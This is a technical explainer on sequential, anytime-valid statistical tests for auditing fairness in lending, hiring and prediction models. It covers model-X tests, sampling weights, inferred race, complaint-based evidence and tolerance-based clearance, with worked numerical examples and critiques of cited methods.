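If the decision doesn't depend on group given role, the real group and the dummy are two draws from the same distribution, and the decision doesn't help identify which is real. W is then as likely to be 1 as −1, no matter how good the prediction model is. Shaer and colleagues avoid choosing λ by averaging the wealth over all values of λ from 0 to 1.

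Suppose the employer accepts 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 in role A. The dummy differs from the real group for 32% of applicants, and when it does, the real group fits the employer's decision better 60% of the time. With accurate predictions and the best λ, the gambler needs about 465 applicants for the role, many of them only because the dummy adds noise. If she draws many dummies for each applicant and averages the scores, she needs about 249. In Shaer and colleagues' simulations, this averaging raised power by up to about 20 percentage points.

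Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, replace the random dummy with an exact average. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by

(predicted probability of the decision for the real group) / (the same prediction averaged over the groups).

The average for an acceptance, weighted by the known shares, is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76. Accepting someone from group 0 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.80/0.76 = 1.05, and accepting someone from group 1 multiplies it by 0.60/0.76 = 0.79. If the employer treats the groups alike, 80% of the people it accepts are from group 0, so the average multiplier for an acceptance is 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 1. The average multiplier for a refusal is also 1. Grünwald and colleagues prove that no other e-value grows faster on average if the predictions are right. In this example the gambler needs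 about 185 applicants.

For a factor as coarse as role, the auditor can use blocks of four people from group 0 and one from group 1, with the e-value for approval rates, instead of a model-X test. This also takes about 185 applicants and doesn't require knowledge of who applies. Model-X tests are useful when the factors are too many or too fine for blocks.

### Can the auditor know that distribution?

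The auditor knows this probability if she assigns the protected attribute herself. For example, she can submit invented applications and toss a coin to decide each applicant's sex, so the probability is one half whatever else the application contains. Grünwald and colleagues give randomised clinical trials as the leading case, where the researchers choose who gets the treatment.

With real applicants she has to estimate it. Shaer and colleagues suggest using a large set of records that contain the attribute and the other factors but not the outcome. For a fairness audit, the records have to describe people who actually apply. Census data might show two groups of equal size even though applicants for role A split 80:20. The employer's past applications are better, as long as the kind of people who apply hasn't changed. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence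 testing* (2022) reports that researchers usually fit the distribution to the same data they are testing and then treat it as known.

Errors in the estimate can lead to a false accusation. Suppose the employer accepts 80% of both groups in role A and group 0 makes up 90% of its applicants, but the auditor draws dummies as if the share were 80%. If her prediction model gives group 0 even a slightly higher chance of acceptance, the real group wins more often than the dummy, because 90% of accepted people are from group 0 but only 80% of the dummies are. With the best λ, the gambler reaches $20 after about 430 applicants.

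Grünwald and colleagues show that over the first N applicants, the false alarm rate is at most α plus the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of all N attributes, given the other factors. This distance is the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability they give to the same event, and it grows with N. If the auditor assumes 80% and the truth is 82%, the distance after 1,000 applicants is about 0.58, so the bound is 63% instead of 5%. The actual rate may be much lower, but she can't guarantee it. To keep the bound small, her estimate has to come from a sample much larger than the audit.

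*On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2020) gives a large-sample test with a fixed sample size that needs only the attribute's mean and variance given the other factors, rather than its full distribution. This could help with age, but not with a two-valued attribute, because its mean already determines the whole distribution.

### Tests that estimate as they go

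Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure is an alternative to model-X. The auditor uses the other factors to predict the attribute and, separately, the decision, then multiplies each person's two prediction errors. If decision and attribute are independent given the factors, these products average zero. The predictions don't have to be exact, because a mistake in one matters only to the extent that the other is also wrong. But the product of their mean squared estimation errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of people. With 10,000 applicants, this means, roughly, that the estimated probabilities should typically be off by well under 10 percentage points.

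Waudby-Smith and colleagues turned this into what they believe is the first anytime-valid test of conditional independence that doesn't need the model-X assumption. It uses half the applicants to train the predictions and the other half to test. Its false alarm rate approaches α only as the number of applicants before the first look grows, so a very early stop has no guarantee. The test also checks only an average. If the employer favours group 0 by ten points in role A and group 1 by ten points in role B, and the roles have the same number of applicants, the products can cancel.

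He and Sutherland's test looks for more general patterns by combining estimated predictions with kernels. They compared it with three model-X tests on car insurance premiums in four American states, to see whether premiums depended on a neighbourhood's minority status given drivers' risk factors. To measure false alarms, they grouped drivers with similar risk and shuffled the premiums within each group. On the shuffled data, two of the three model-X tests, which had to estimate their distributions during the audit, rejected almost every time. Shaer and colleagues' test gave fewer false alarms but had little power. He and Sutherland's test rarely gave a false alarm, and its power was competitive or higher.

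One of the two failures was the neural-network test from *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023), which had needed significantly fewer observations than Shaer and colleagues' test on synthetic data with a known distribution. That advantage doesn't justify using it on real applicants. The new test may also raise more false alarms than its low reported rate suggests, because He and Sutherland decided each state by a majority vote across insurers, which can hide false alarms for individual companies.

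Estimation also limits how long an audit can run. If an estimated game gives the gambler an average multiplier of 1.001 instead of 1, her expected wealth after 1,000 bets can be $2.72, and the bound on false alarms rises from 5% to almost 14%. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) therefore defines a monitoring horizon, a number of bets up to which the guarantee approximately holds. The horizon lengthens as the estimates improve. An auditor who relies on estimates can check as often as she likes but should set an end date.

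### When the factor is the true outcome

Equal opportunity and equalised odds condition on the true outcome, which usually has only two values, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. An auditor testing equal opportunity needs only the stratum of repayers, while one testing equalised odds combines repayers and defaulters as she would combine roles. In the lender example from the start, the approval rate among repayers is 90% for both sexes, so all the evidence has to come from defaulters, where the rates are 20% for men and 15% for women. A gambler with the best λ needs about 690 pairs of defaulters, or about 850 if she puts half her dollar on repayers.

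But outcomes arrive late. A default may show within months, while the lender can be sure of repayment only at the end of the loan. If the auditor adds people as soon as she knows their outcomes, the first repayers will be people with short loans, who may not be typical. She can avoid this by fixing a follow-up period, for example by counting anyone who makes every payment for twelve months as a repayer, and adding people in the order they applied. With that follow-up period, even an audit that stops after a few applicants takes more than a year. Because the auditor knows each decision long before the outcome, the gambler has to set her bet without looking at the decisions that are still waiting for outcomes. Otherwise she would be betting on results she has already seen.

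The missing outcomes of applicants the lender refused are harder to deal with. The lender can observe repayment only among applicants it approved, so the approval rate among observed repayers is 100% in both groups, and comparing the rates is uninformative.

In the lender example, 45 of the 55 approved men and 36 of the 45 approved women repay. Nobody knows whether the 45 refused men and 55 refused women would have repaid. The approval rate among men who would repay is 50% if all the refused men would have repaid and 100% if none would have. For women, the range is 40% to 100%. The gap could therefore be anything from 60 points in favour of men to 50 points in favour of women, and a million more applicants in the same proportions would not narrow that range.

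To test equal opportunity, the auditor needs outcomes for some of the people the model would refuse. Comparing repayment rates among approved applicants, which are 82% for men and 80% for women, tests a different criterion. A lender can provide the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse, though this will lead to some extra defaults. If it approves one in twenty, each of them has to count as twenty people, so the audit takes much longer. The auditor can also run the model on past customers whose outcomes are known, but an earlier lender has already selected those people.

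### Who decides what is legitimate?

The employer with two roles would argue that people choose which job to apply for, and that it judges everyone who wants the same job by the same standard. On that view, the 30-point gap comes from applicants' choices, and using a test that ignores roles means blaming the employer for them.

A critic could reply that the employer influences those choices. It may advertise role A mainly to group 0, or its recruiters may steer group 1 towards role B. The role would then be partly the employer's decision, and a test within roles would miss the discrimination it was meant to find. As in Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, the records can be identical whether or not the employer influences the choices, so no test that uses only group, role and decision can distinguish the two cases.

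The same dispute arises over other factors, such as prior convictions. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, two defendants with equal records may have behaved differently. Comparing them then treats the effect of policing as a difference in conduct. A true outcome can reflect earlier discrimination in the same way.

Adding more factors does not make an audit more rigorous. If the auditor includes the model's own score as a factor, and the model approves everyone above a threshold, the score determines the decision and no test can find a gap, whatever went into the score. But leaving out a licence that the law requires for a job would make an employer look unfair for obeying the law. A factor is easier to defend if the job or loan really requires it and the audited organisation had no part in shaping it.

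The auditor can't make this choice with statistics alone, but she can keep the results from influencing it. She should name the factors and give her reasons before the audit starts, then report the gap with and without any disputed factor. She can also test whether a factor is distributed differently across the groups. For the two-role employer, that test would detect the 60-point difference in who applies for role A, which is a reason to investigate how the employer recruits.

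## What if the audit data are not a random sample, or the protected attribute is unknown?

Suppose a lender has two branches, north and south, which serve equal numbers of men and women. The north branch approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and the south branch approves 45% of men and 60% of women. Overall the lender approves 52.5% of each sex, so it satisfies statistical parity. But the auditor takes three quarters of her records from the north branch, perhaps because it keeps better files. In her data, 56% of men and 49% of women are approved, and a gambler with the best λ reaches $20 after about 532 pairs.

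The false accusation comes from how the auditor collected the records, not from when she stopped. An anytime-valid test lets her stop at any time, but it assumes that each new pair is a random draw from the population she wants to make a claim about. Here the test correctly rejects equal approval rates for a population that is three-quarters northern. Collecting more records in the same way will make her more certain of the wrong conclusion.

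### Weighting the decisions

The auditor can correct the imbalance if she knows how likely she was to pick each kind of applicant. She gives each decision a weight ω, which is the applicant's share of the population divided by their share of the sample. Northern applicants get a weight of 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and southern applicants get 0.50/0.25, or 2. Chugg and colleagues put these weights into the usual bet on the difference between a man's decision and a woman's, so that each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by

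1 + λL(ω<sub>man</sub> × his decision − ω<sub>woman</sub> × her decision).

The factor L, which is 1 divided by twice the largest possible weight, keeps her wealth from going below zero. A man's weighted decision now averages 0.75 × 2/3 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.45 = 0.525. A woman's average is the same, so the game is fair again.

The auditor can use different sampling policies for men and women and change them in response to earlier results, as long as she fixes them before each draw. This lets her concentrate on the cases she expects to be most informative. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an auditor who sees a cheap automatic judgment of every case and decides which ones a person should check. The plain average of the checked cases is generally biased. Weighting each checked case by the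 inverse of its probability of being checked removes the bias, no matter when the auditor stops.

Weighting can correct a non-random sample only if every kind of applicant has some chance of selection. If the auditor never visits the south branch, no weighting of data from other branches can correct for its missing applicants. Repayment outcomes pose the same problem because they are missing for refused applicants.

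### The cost of weights

With a largest weight of 2, L is 1/4. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of order

log(1/(Δ²L²α)) / (Δ²L²).

This is the bound for a random sample with the gap Δ replaced by ΔL. For L = 1/4, it is at least 16 times as large as the random-sample bound. The paper's text describes the increase as a factor of roughly 1/L, which would be only 4, but the formula gives 1/L².

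Weighting can lengthen the audit by much less than either figure. Suppose another lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women at both branches, and the auditor again takes three quarters of her records from the north. With a random sample and the best λ, the gambler needs 134 pairs. Weighting makes the payoffs more variable, raising their average square from 0.51 to 0.86, so the gambler needs about 229 pairs. The online Newton step keeps λ at or below 1/2, so λL is at most 1/8. This is a little below the best value and lengthens the audit to at least 248 pairs.

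The 2 in the definition of L is also unnecessary. Both weighted decisions are nonnegative, so their difference can't exceed the largest weight, and L could be 1 divided by that weight. In this example, the limit on λ would then no longer matter.

Chugg and colleagues tested the method on their synthetic insurance data, where the model predicts higher average risk for men than for women. They drew a region with the probabilities below, then drew a person at random from that region.

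| Policy | North-east | North-west | South-east | South-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% |

If each region held a quarter of the population, people in the north-east would have a weight of 2.5 under the first policy and 5 under the other two. A weight of 5 makes L equal to 1/10 and increases the bound at least a hundredfold. In the experiment, betting took longer under all three policies than with a random sample, but its false alarm rate stayed within α and it was still faster than the corrected permutation tests, which were run on random samples.

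### When the population is only estimated

The auditor needs to know the make-up of the population to calculate the weights. If she has only an estimate, Chugg and colleagues require her to know two numbers, δ<sub>min</sub> and δ<sub>max</sub>, such that the estimated share divided by the true share lies between them for every kind of applicant. To bet that men do better, the gambler divides the man's weighted decision by δ<sub>max</sub> and the woman's by δ<sub>min</sub>, then subtracts the second from the first. On average the result is no more than the true gap, so if the lender approves both sexes equally often, the gambler can't expect to make money with a positive λ.

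With a negative λ, the inequality reverses and the guarantee fails. Suppose the estimate could be off by 10% in either direction but happens to be exact, and the lender approves half of each sex. The adjusted difference averages 0.5/1.1 − 0.5/0.9, or about −0.10, so a gambler who bets on women makes money on average from a lender that meets the criterion. The paper chooses λ with the online Newton step, which allows negative bets. The auditor should instead divide the dollar between two games, with the men's and women's roles swapped in the second, and allow only nonnegative bets in both. She rejects when her combined total reaches $20.

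Chugg and colleagues note that a poor estimate slows the test down. It can also prevent the test from ever detecting a gap. If the lender in the same example approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the adjusted difference is 0.60/1.1 − 0.50/0.9, which is slightly negative. The test would eventually detect a gap only if the lender approved men at least 1.22 times as often as women.

### Sampling from a file of past decisions

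Sometimes the auditor has a fixed file of past decisions and wants to know whether it contains a gap. If the file lists everyone's sex and decision, she can calculate the gap directly. Sampling is useful when each record takes work, for example when someone has to look up the applicant's sex or repayment history by hand.

The auditor draws records at random without replacement, so every draw changes what is left. Suppose the file holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the first 100 random pairs favour the man 33 times and the woman 18 times. If the approval rates in the whole file are equal, the remaining 900 men must have 15 fewer approvals than the remaining 900 women. The next difference g therefore averages −15/900, or about −0.017, instead of zero. If the payoffs were still set as if g averaged zero, a gambler could make money from a fair file by betting that the trend will reverse.

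The solution in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* is to centre each bet on the average of the records not yet drawn. If the N records have an average of m, the average of those left before draw t is

(Nm − sum of the first t − 1 results) / (N − t + 1).

For the file of men and women, the gambler bets on g + 0.017 in the next round. The unknown common approval rate cancels out because the file has as many men as women. If the numbers of men and women differ, the auditor can keep a confidence sequence for each sex, each with a false alarm rate of α/2, and reject when the two no longer overlap.

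The only randomness in this test comes from the order of the draws, so the test remains valid however the decisions in the file depend on each other. But the auditor has to shuffle the file, because reading it in date order would remove the guarantee. Her finding applies only to the file, not to the lender's future decisions.

Uncertainty falls to zero as the auditor checks the whole file. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, use this to build narrower intervals, but only for a sample size fixed in advance. *RiLACS* (2021) describes election audits that can stop early. Auditors draw ballots without replacement and certify the reported result once every value in the confidence sequence agrees with it. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend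 the idea to financial transactions, which an auditor can draw with unequal probabilities.

Choosing records well can greatly reduce the number of checks an audit needs. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited a set of 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya, where each check required an expert. They drew records at random, used predictions from earlier checks to set each record's probability of selection, and corrected for the unequal probabilities. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points took 603 checks, compared with a median of 4,021 for an earlier anytime-valid method. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are bad, but the audit then takes longer.

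### Guessing race from names and addresses

An auditor may have a random sample and still not know who belongs to which group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that lenders in the United States must record race for mortgages but generally may not collect it for other loans. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that this hinders both regulators and the lenders' own compliance officers.

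A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. The formula is

P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probability that she is Black is (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or two thirds.

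The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that this fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. Regulators have still relied on the method. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), it supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

### Random errors shrink the gap

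The simplest case is two groups of equal size in which 15% of people are assigned to the wrong group at random. Each recorded group is then a mixture of 85% of one true group and 15% of the other. If the lender approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the recorded rates are

0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 45% = 57.75% and 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 45% = 47.25%.

The gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.5, which is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 of its true size. An audit's length grows roughly with 1/Δ², so it about doubles, and with the best λ the gambler needs 272 pairs instead of 134. The false alarm guarantee still holds, because mixing two groups with the same approval rate can't create a difference.

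The loss is larger when one group is small. If 10% of applicants belong to a minority and the same 15% of labels are wrong, 61% of the people recorded as minority actually belong to the majority. The measured gap is then 37% of its true size, and the audit takes about seven times as long. Xin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for regression, where errors in recorded race turn each group's estimated effect into a weighted mixture of the true effects.

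### Errors that hide or create a gap

Errors in inferred race are rarely random, because where people live is related to both their race and their income. In one of Chen and colleagues' invented examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds a gap of 100 points. In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears to be 46 points.

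With other approval rates, the same neighbourhoods can make a gap appear where none exists or hide a large one. The table shows this for two invented lenders. The first neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the second has 30 white and 70 Black.

| | Lender X | Lender Y |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants, first neighbourhood | 60% | 50% |
| Black applicants, first neighbourhood | 75% | 30% |
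| White applicants, second neighbourhood | 40% | 65% |
| Black applicants, second neighbourhood | 45% | 35% |
| True rates, white and Black | 54% and 54% | 54.5% and 33.5% |
| Rates by inferred race | 64.5% and 43.5% | 44% and 44% |

Lender X satisfies statistical parity, but a gambler who relies on inferred race reaches $20 after about 68 pairs. Lender Y has a 21-point gap between the actual racial groups, but the same gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting it. In both cases the test is valid for the inferred groups, which aren't the groups the auditor cares about.

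The auditor can also count each decision towards both groups, in proportion to the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning each person to one group. Chen and colleagues show that this removes the bias if decisions don't depend on race among people with the same name and address. In their first example, it gives the correct gap of 40 points. But the method can also fail if decisions depend on race among neighbours, as auditors usually suspect. It gives a gap of 8.4 points for lender X and zero for lender Y. On real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to one group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the probability required for assignment. The proportional method tended to understate the gap.

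Using inferred race can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which it exaggerated disparities and later lending studies in which it understated them. Their own analysis, which combined North Carolina voters' self-reported race with car insurance premiums, found that errors could go in either direction. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true disparity is at least as large as her estimate. If she can obtain self-reported race for a random subsample, she can check how the errors in inferred race relate to the decisions, although people who decline to answer may differ from those who respond.

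### Learning from individual complaints

Sometimes the auditor has no decision records, only reports from people who believe the system treated them badly. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group is over-represented among these reports. The null hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is at most β times its share of the population eligible to report.

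Suppose women under 30 make up 10% of a lender's applicants and β is 1.5. Under the null hypothesis, they then file at most 15% of the reports. For each report, the gambler multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.85λ if it comes from a woman under 30 and by 1 − 0.15λ if it doesn't, with λ between 0 and 1. If women under 30 file 25% of the reports and the gambler uses the best λ, she reaches $20 after about 89 reports.

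This establishes that young women are over-represented among those who complain, but not that the lender harms them more. To infer harm from reports, Dai and colleagues use the number of reports per harmful decision. A group's over-representation equals its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the population average) multiplied by the ratio of its reports per harm to the average. If the over-representation is at least β and the auditor assumes that this ratio is at most b, the relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and it files at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

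Dai and colleagues replayed reports made to an American database in 2021 of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a stricter threshold for each group so that the overall false alarm rate stayed at 10%. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β = 3, it took 80 and 302 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The researchers knew in hindsight which side effect to look for, though they note that early case reports could have prompted the same search.

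They also simulated mortgage complaints, using about 183,000 applications from 2019 that three large American lenders had refused. A refusal counted as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, under three assumptions about who complains. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

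| Who complains | Highest reports per harm of any group, relative to average | Reports to first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports to first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone who is refused | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

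(One of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425 had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.)

The test usually found groups that the lenders refused more often despite healthy finances, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did so well. When everyone who is refused complains, b has to be 2.3 to cover every group. An alarm at β = 1.8 then guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 1.8/2.3, or 0.78, so a flagged group could be harmed less than average. Flagged groups might not have high risks in a database where the groups that complain most are not the ones the lender harms most.

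### Who reports?

The value of b can't be estimated from the reports. If a newspaper runs a story about young women who were refused loans, more young women may complain even though the lender hasn't changed. The test would also miss a group that suffers twice the average rate of harm but files half as many reports per harm, because its share of the reports would match its share of applicants.

Reporting is probably more reliable for vaccines than for loans. Myocarditis is a medical diagnosis, and doctors and manufacturers must report some cases. A refused applicant rarely knows whether the lender approved similar people, so they may never suspect that they were wrongly refused.

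The test also requires each group's share of the eligible population. In the vaccine example, Dai and colleagues had separate vaccination figures for age and sex and multiplied them to estimate the share of each combination. The basic version of the test assumes that reports are independent draws from an unchanging population, which a campaign that files hundreds of identical complaints in a week would violate. Dai and colleagues explain how to relax this assumption.

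Whoever runs the database can publish with each alarm how much the group would have to over-report for its risk of harm to be no higher than average. If the test has rejected β = 2.5 for young women, they would have to file at least 2.5 times the average number of reports per harm. A regulator who finds that implausible has good reason to demand the lender's decision records and test the approval rates directly.

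## Can an auditor stop early and clear a system whose gap is small?

Suppose a regulator tests a lender's approval rates directly, and after 500 pairs of applicants the gambler's wealth has never reached $20. If the lender asks for a letter confirming that it treats men and women alike, the regulator can't write one on this evidence, because the test may have had too little data. The gambler needs about 1,200 pairs to detect a gap of 5 points, even with the best λ. Low wealth doesn't prove equal treatment either. In the ten-pair run described earlier, the gambler's wealth fell to 47 cents because she had bet badly, even though the lender was favouring men.

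Some published methods still treat a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof of fairness. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval for the gap contains zero. Small samples give wide intervals, so a system is more likely to get this certificate when the auditor collects less data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) charts the group sizes below which a test has no power. If a model refuses 40% of all applicants, it has to refuse 8 people in a group of 10 before the difference is significant at α = 0.05. At the same refusal rate, a group of three can never produce a significant result, because all three would be refused by chance 6.4% of the time.

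An auditor can't confirm that a gap is exactly zero by sampling, however large the sample. Suppose she samples 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and uses a rule that leads her to declare exact equality 95% of the time when a lender approves half of each sex. A lender whose approval rates differ by 0.1 percentage points produces almost the same data, so she would also declare exact equality for that lender at least 93% of the time. A larger sample would let her distinguish these two lenders, but she still couldn't distinguish a lender with no gap from one with an even smaller gap. She can confirm exact equality only for past decisions, by counting them in a complete file.

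### Two opposite tests

The auditor can set a tolerance ε, the largest gap she considers acceptable, and then test two null hypotheses.

- To prove a violation, she has to reject the hypothesis that the gap is at most ε in either direction.
- To clear the system, she has to reject the hypothesis that the gap is at least ε in one direction or the other.

If she can't reject either hypothesis, the audit is undecided.

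*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), by three of the four researchers behind the certificate, uses a tolerance ε to certify violations. The method calculates a lower confidence limit for the gap in a direction chosen beforehand. If the limit is above ε, the auditor certifies a violation. If it is between zero and ε, the data show a gap but don't establish that it exceeds ε. If it is zero, the data don't establish a gap. None of these results clears the system, because that requires an upper confidence limit. The method also assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

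### Betting that the gap exceeds the tolerance

Chugg and colleagues extend their betting test to a tolerance by playing two games at once. As before, g is the man's decision minus the woman's. The payoffs in Chugg and colleagues multiply wealth by

1 + λ(g − ε) in one game and 1 + λ(−g − ε) in the other.

The gambler makes money in one game if the lender favours men by more than ε, and in the other if it favours women by more than ε. Each game starts with $1, and the auditor declares a violation when the balance in either game reaches 2/α, which is $40 at α = 0.05. The threshold doubles because a compliant lender could now trigger a false alarm in either game, with a probability of at most 2.5% in each.

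As with estimated weights, the guarantee holds only if λ is never negative. The paper allows λ to range from −1/(1 − ε) to 1/(1 + ε), which keeps wealth from going below zero but can still let the game favor the gambler. Suppose a lender approves half of each sex and ε is 0.05. Then g − ε averages −0.05, so a negative bet makes money on average. With λ = −0.1, the gambler reaches $40 after about 1,480 pairs, and the auditor accuses a lender that has no gap. The online Newton step would learn to make such bets, but the auditor can prevent them by replacing every negative λ with zero.

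The length of the audit depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of order

log(1/(α(Δ − ε)²)) / (Δ − ε)².

The table shows the effect for the lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women, assuming the gambler uses the best λ and decisions arrive in their expected proportions.

| Tolerance | Gap beyond the tolerance | Pairs to reach $40 |
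|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 points | 165 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 367 |
| 10 points | 5 points | 1,453 |
| 15 points | 0 points | at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it |

### Clearing the lender

To clear a system, the gambler bets against the claim that the gap is large. Sokolova and Sokolov describe such a bet for drug trials, where it is used to show that a treatment falls short of the smallest useful effect. The lending audit needs two games. In the game against the claim that the lender favours men by at least ε, wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(ε − g). In the game against the claim that the lender favours women by at least ε, it is multiplied by 1 + λ(ε + g). In both games, λ must be between 0 and 1/(1 − ε).

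The auditor clears the lender once both games have reached 1/α, or $20. She doesn't have to double the threshold this time, because if the lender favours men by ε or more, she can clear it wrongly only if the game against that claim reaches $20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Koobs and Koning use the smaller of the two wealths as a single e-value for this purpose.

An auditor can use a confidence sequence for the gap to reach either verdict. She clears the lender when the whole interval lies inside the tolerance, declares a violation when the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise continues. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that she ever reaches a wrong verdict is at most 5%. Sokolova and Sokolov consider this approach easier to explain to a trial's monitoring committee, because the interval shows which effects remain plausible.

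Suppose the lender approves 51% of men and 50% of women, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. A positive gap means that the lender favours men. The gambler stakes 0.08 in every game, and a candidate gap is ruled out when the gambler's money in a game against it reaches $40. If decisions arrive in their expected proportions, the confidence sequence narrows as follows.

| Pairs | 95% confidence sequence for the gap | Verdict |
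|---|---|---|
| 500 | −10.2 to 12.2 points | continue |
| 1,000 | −5.6 to 7.6 points | continue |
| 2,000 | −3.3 to 5.3 points | continue |
| 2,400 | −2.9 to 4.9 points | clear |

The interval first fits inside the tolerance after about 2,300 pairs. An auditor who only wants to clear the lender can use the threshold of $20 and needs about 1,870 pairs.

Clearance is slow even for a lender with no gap, because ruling out a 5-point gap takes about as much evidence as detecting one. With a $40 threshold and the best λ, the auditor needs about 1,480 pairs if the true gap is zero and 9,200 if it is 3 points. Actual audits usually take longer because both games have to succeed, and a lucky run for men helps one and hurts the other. If the gap is exactly 5 points, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a verdict. A clearance also covers only the two groups compared, so a lender cleared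 on sex could still treat older women badly.

### Stopping for lack of prospects

An auditor may also want to stop an audit early if she is unlikely to find a gap. Medical statisticians call this stopping for futility. It can't raise the false alarm rate, because she doesn't flag the system when she stops, but it can make her miss a real gap.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* gives a rule for when to stop. The auditor assumes a gap large enough to matter, uses the results so far to calculate the probability that her planned test will miss it, and stops when this probability passes a limit. Suppose she planned to test a lender with 173 men and 173 women, which gives 80% power against approval rates of 60% and 45%. After 100 pairs, the lender has favoured the man in only two more pairs than the woman. Even if the true rates are 60% and 45%, the planned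 test now has about an 81% chance of missing the gap. She can reasonably spend the rest of her budget elsewhere, but she should report that she stopped without a finding.

An auditor who wants to limit the risk of giving up on a real violation can require a reverse test to reject a large gap before she stops. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) uses this approach for cancer drugs. Researchers abandon a drug when the evidence against a worthwhile response rate reaches 1/β, so the probability of abandoning a worthwhile drug is at most β. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 5. An auditor using that threshold could rule out a 15-point gap in either direction after about 72 pairs if the lender approves half of each sex. She could then clear the system, but her report should state both the 15-point tolerance and the 20% risk of error.

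Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, recover some of the power an auditor loses by giving up early. A gambler who stops with 40 cents can no longer win anything with that money. Fischer and Ramdas set her wealth to zero when she stops and make her earlier multipliers slightly larger to compensate, which keeps the game fair. To calculate how much larger, the auditor has to know how the multipliers are distributed under the null hypothesis.

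### An experiment with a tolerance of five points

In June 2026, Pitsiorlas and colleagues released a study of audits that can end in a violation or a clearance. They audited the income-prediction models described earlier, again with a tolerance of 0.05. For each dataset, Adult and the American Community Survey (ACS), they audited a carefully trained neural network and a smaller one trained only briefly.

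Each audit drew people at random, without replacement, from data that had not been used to train the model. For equal opportunity, it drew only people who actually earned more than $50,000. The audit ended at a verdict, after 4,000 queries, or when nobody was left to draw. The researchers ran each audit 20 times. The table gives the results for audits in which the auditor saw only the model's decisions.

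| Data and criterion | True gap | Violation declared | Cleared | Inconclusive | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 0.172 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Adult, statistical parity | 0.171 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 215 |
| ACS, statistical parity | 0.092 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| ACS, statistical parity | 0.089 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,412 |
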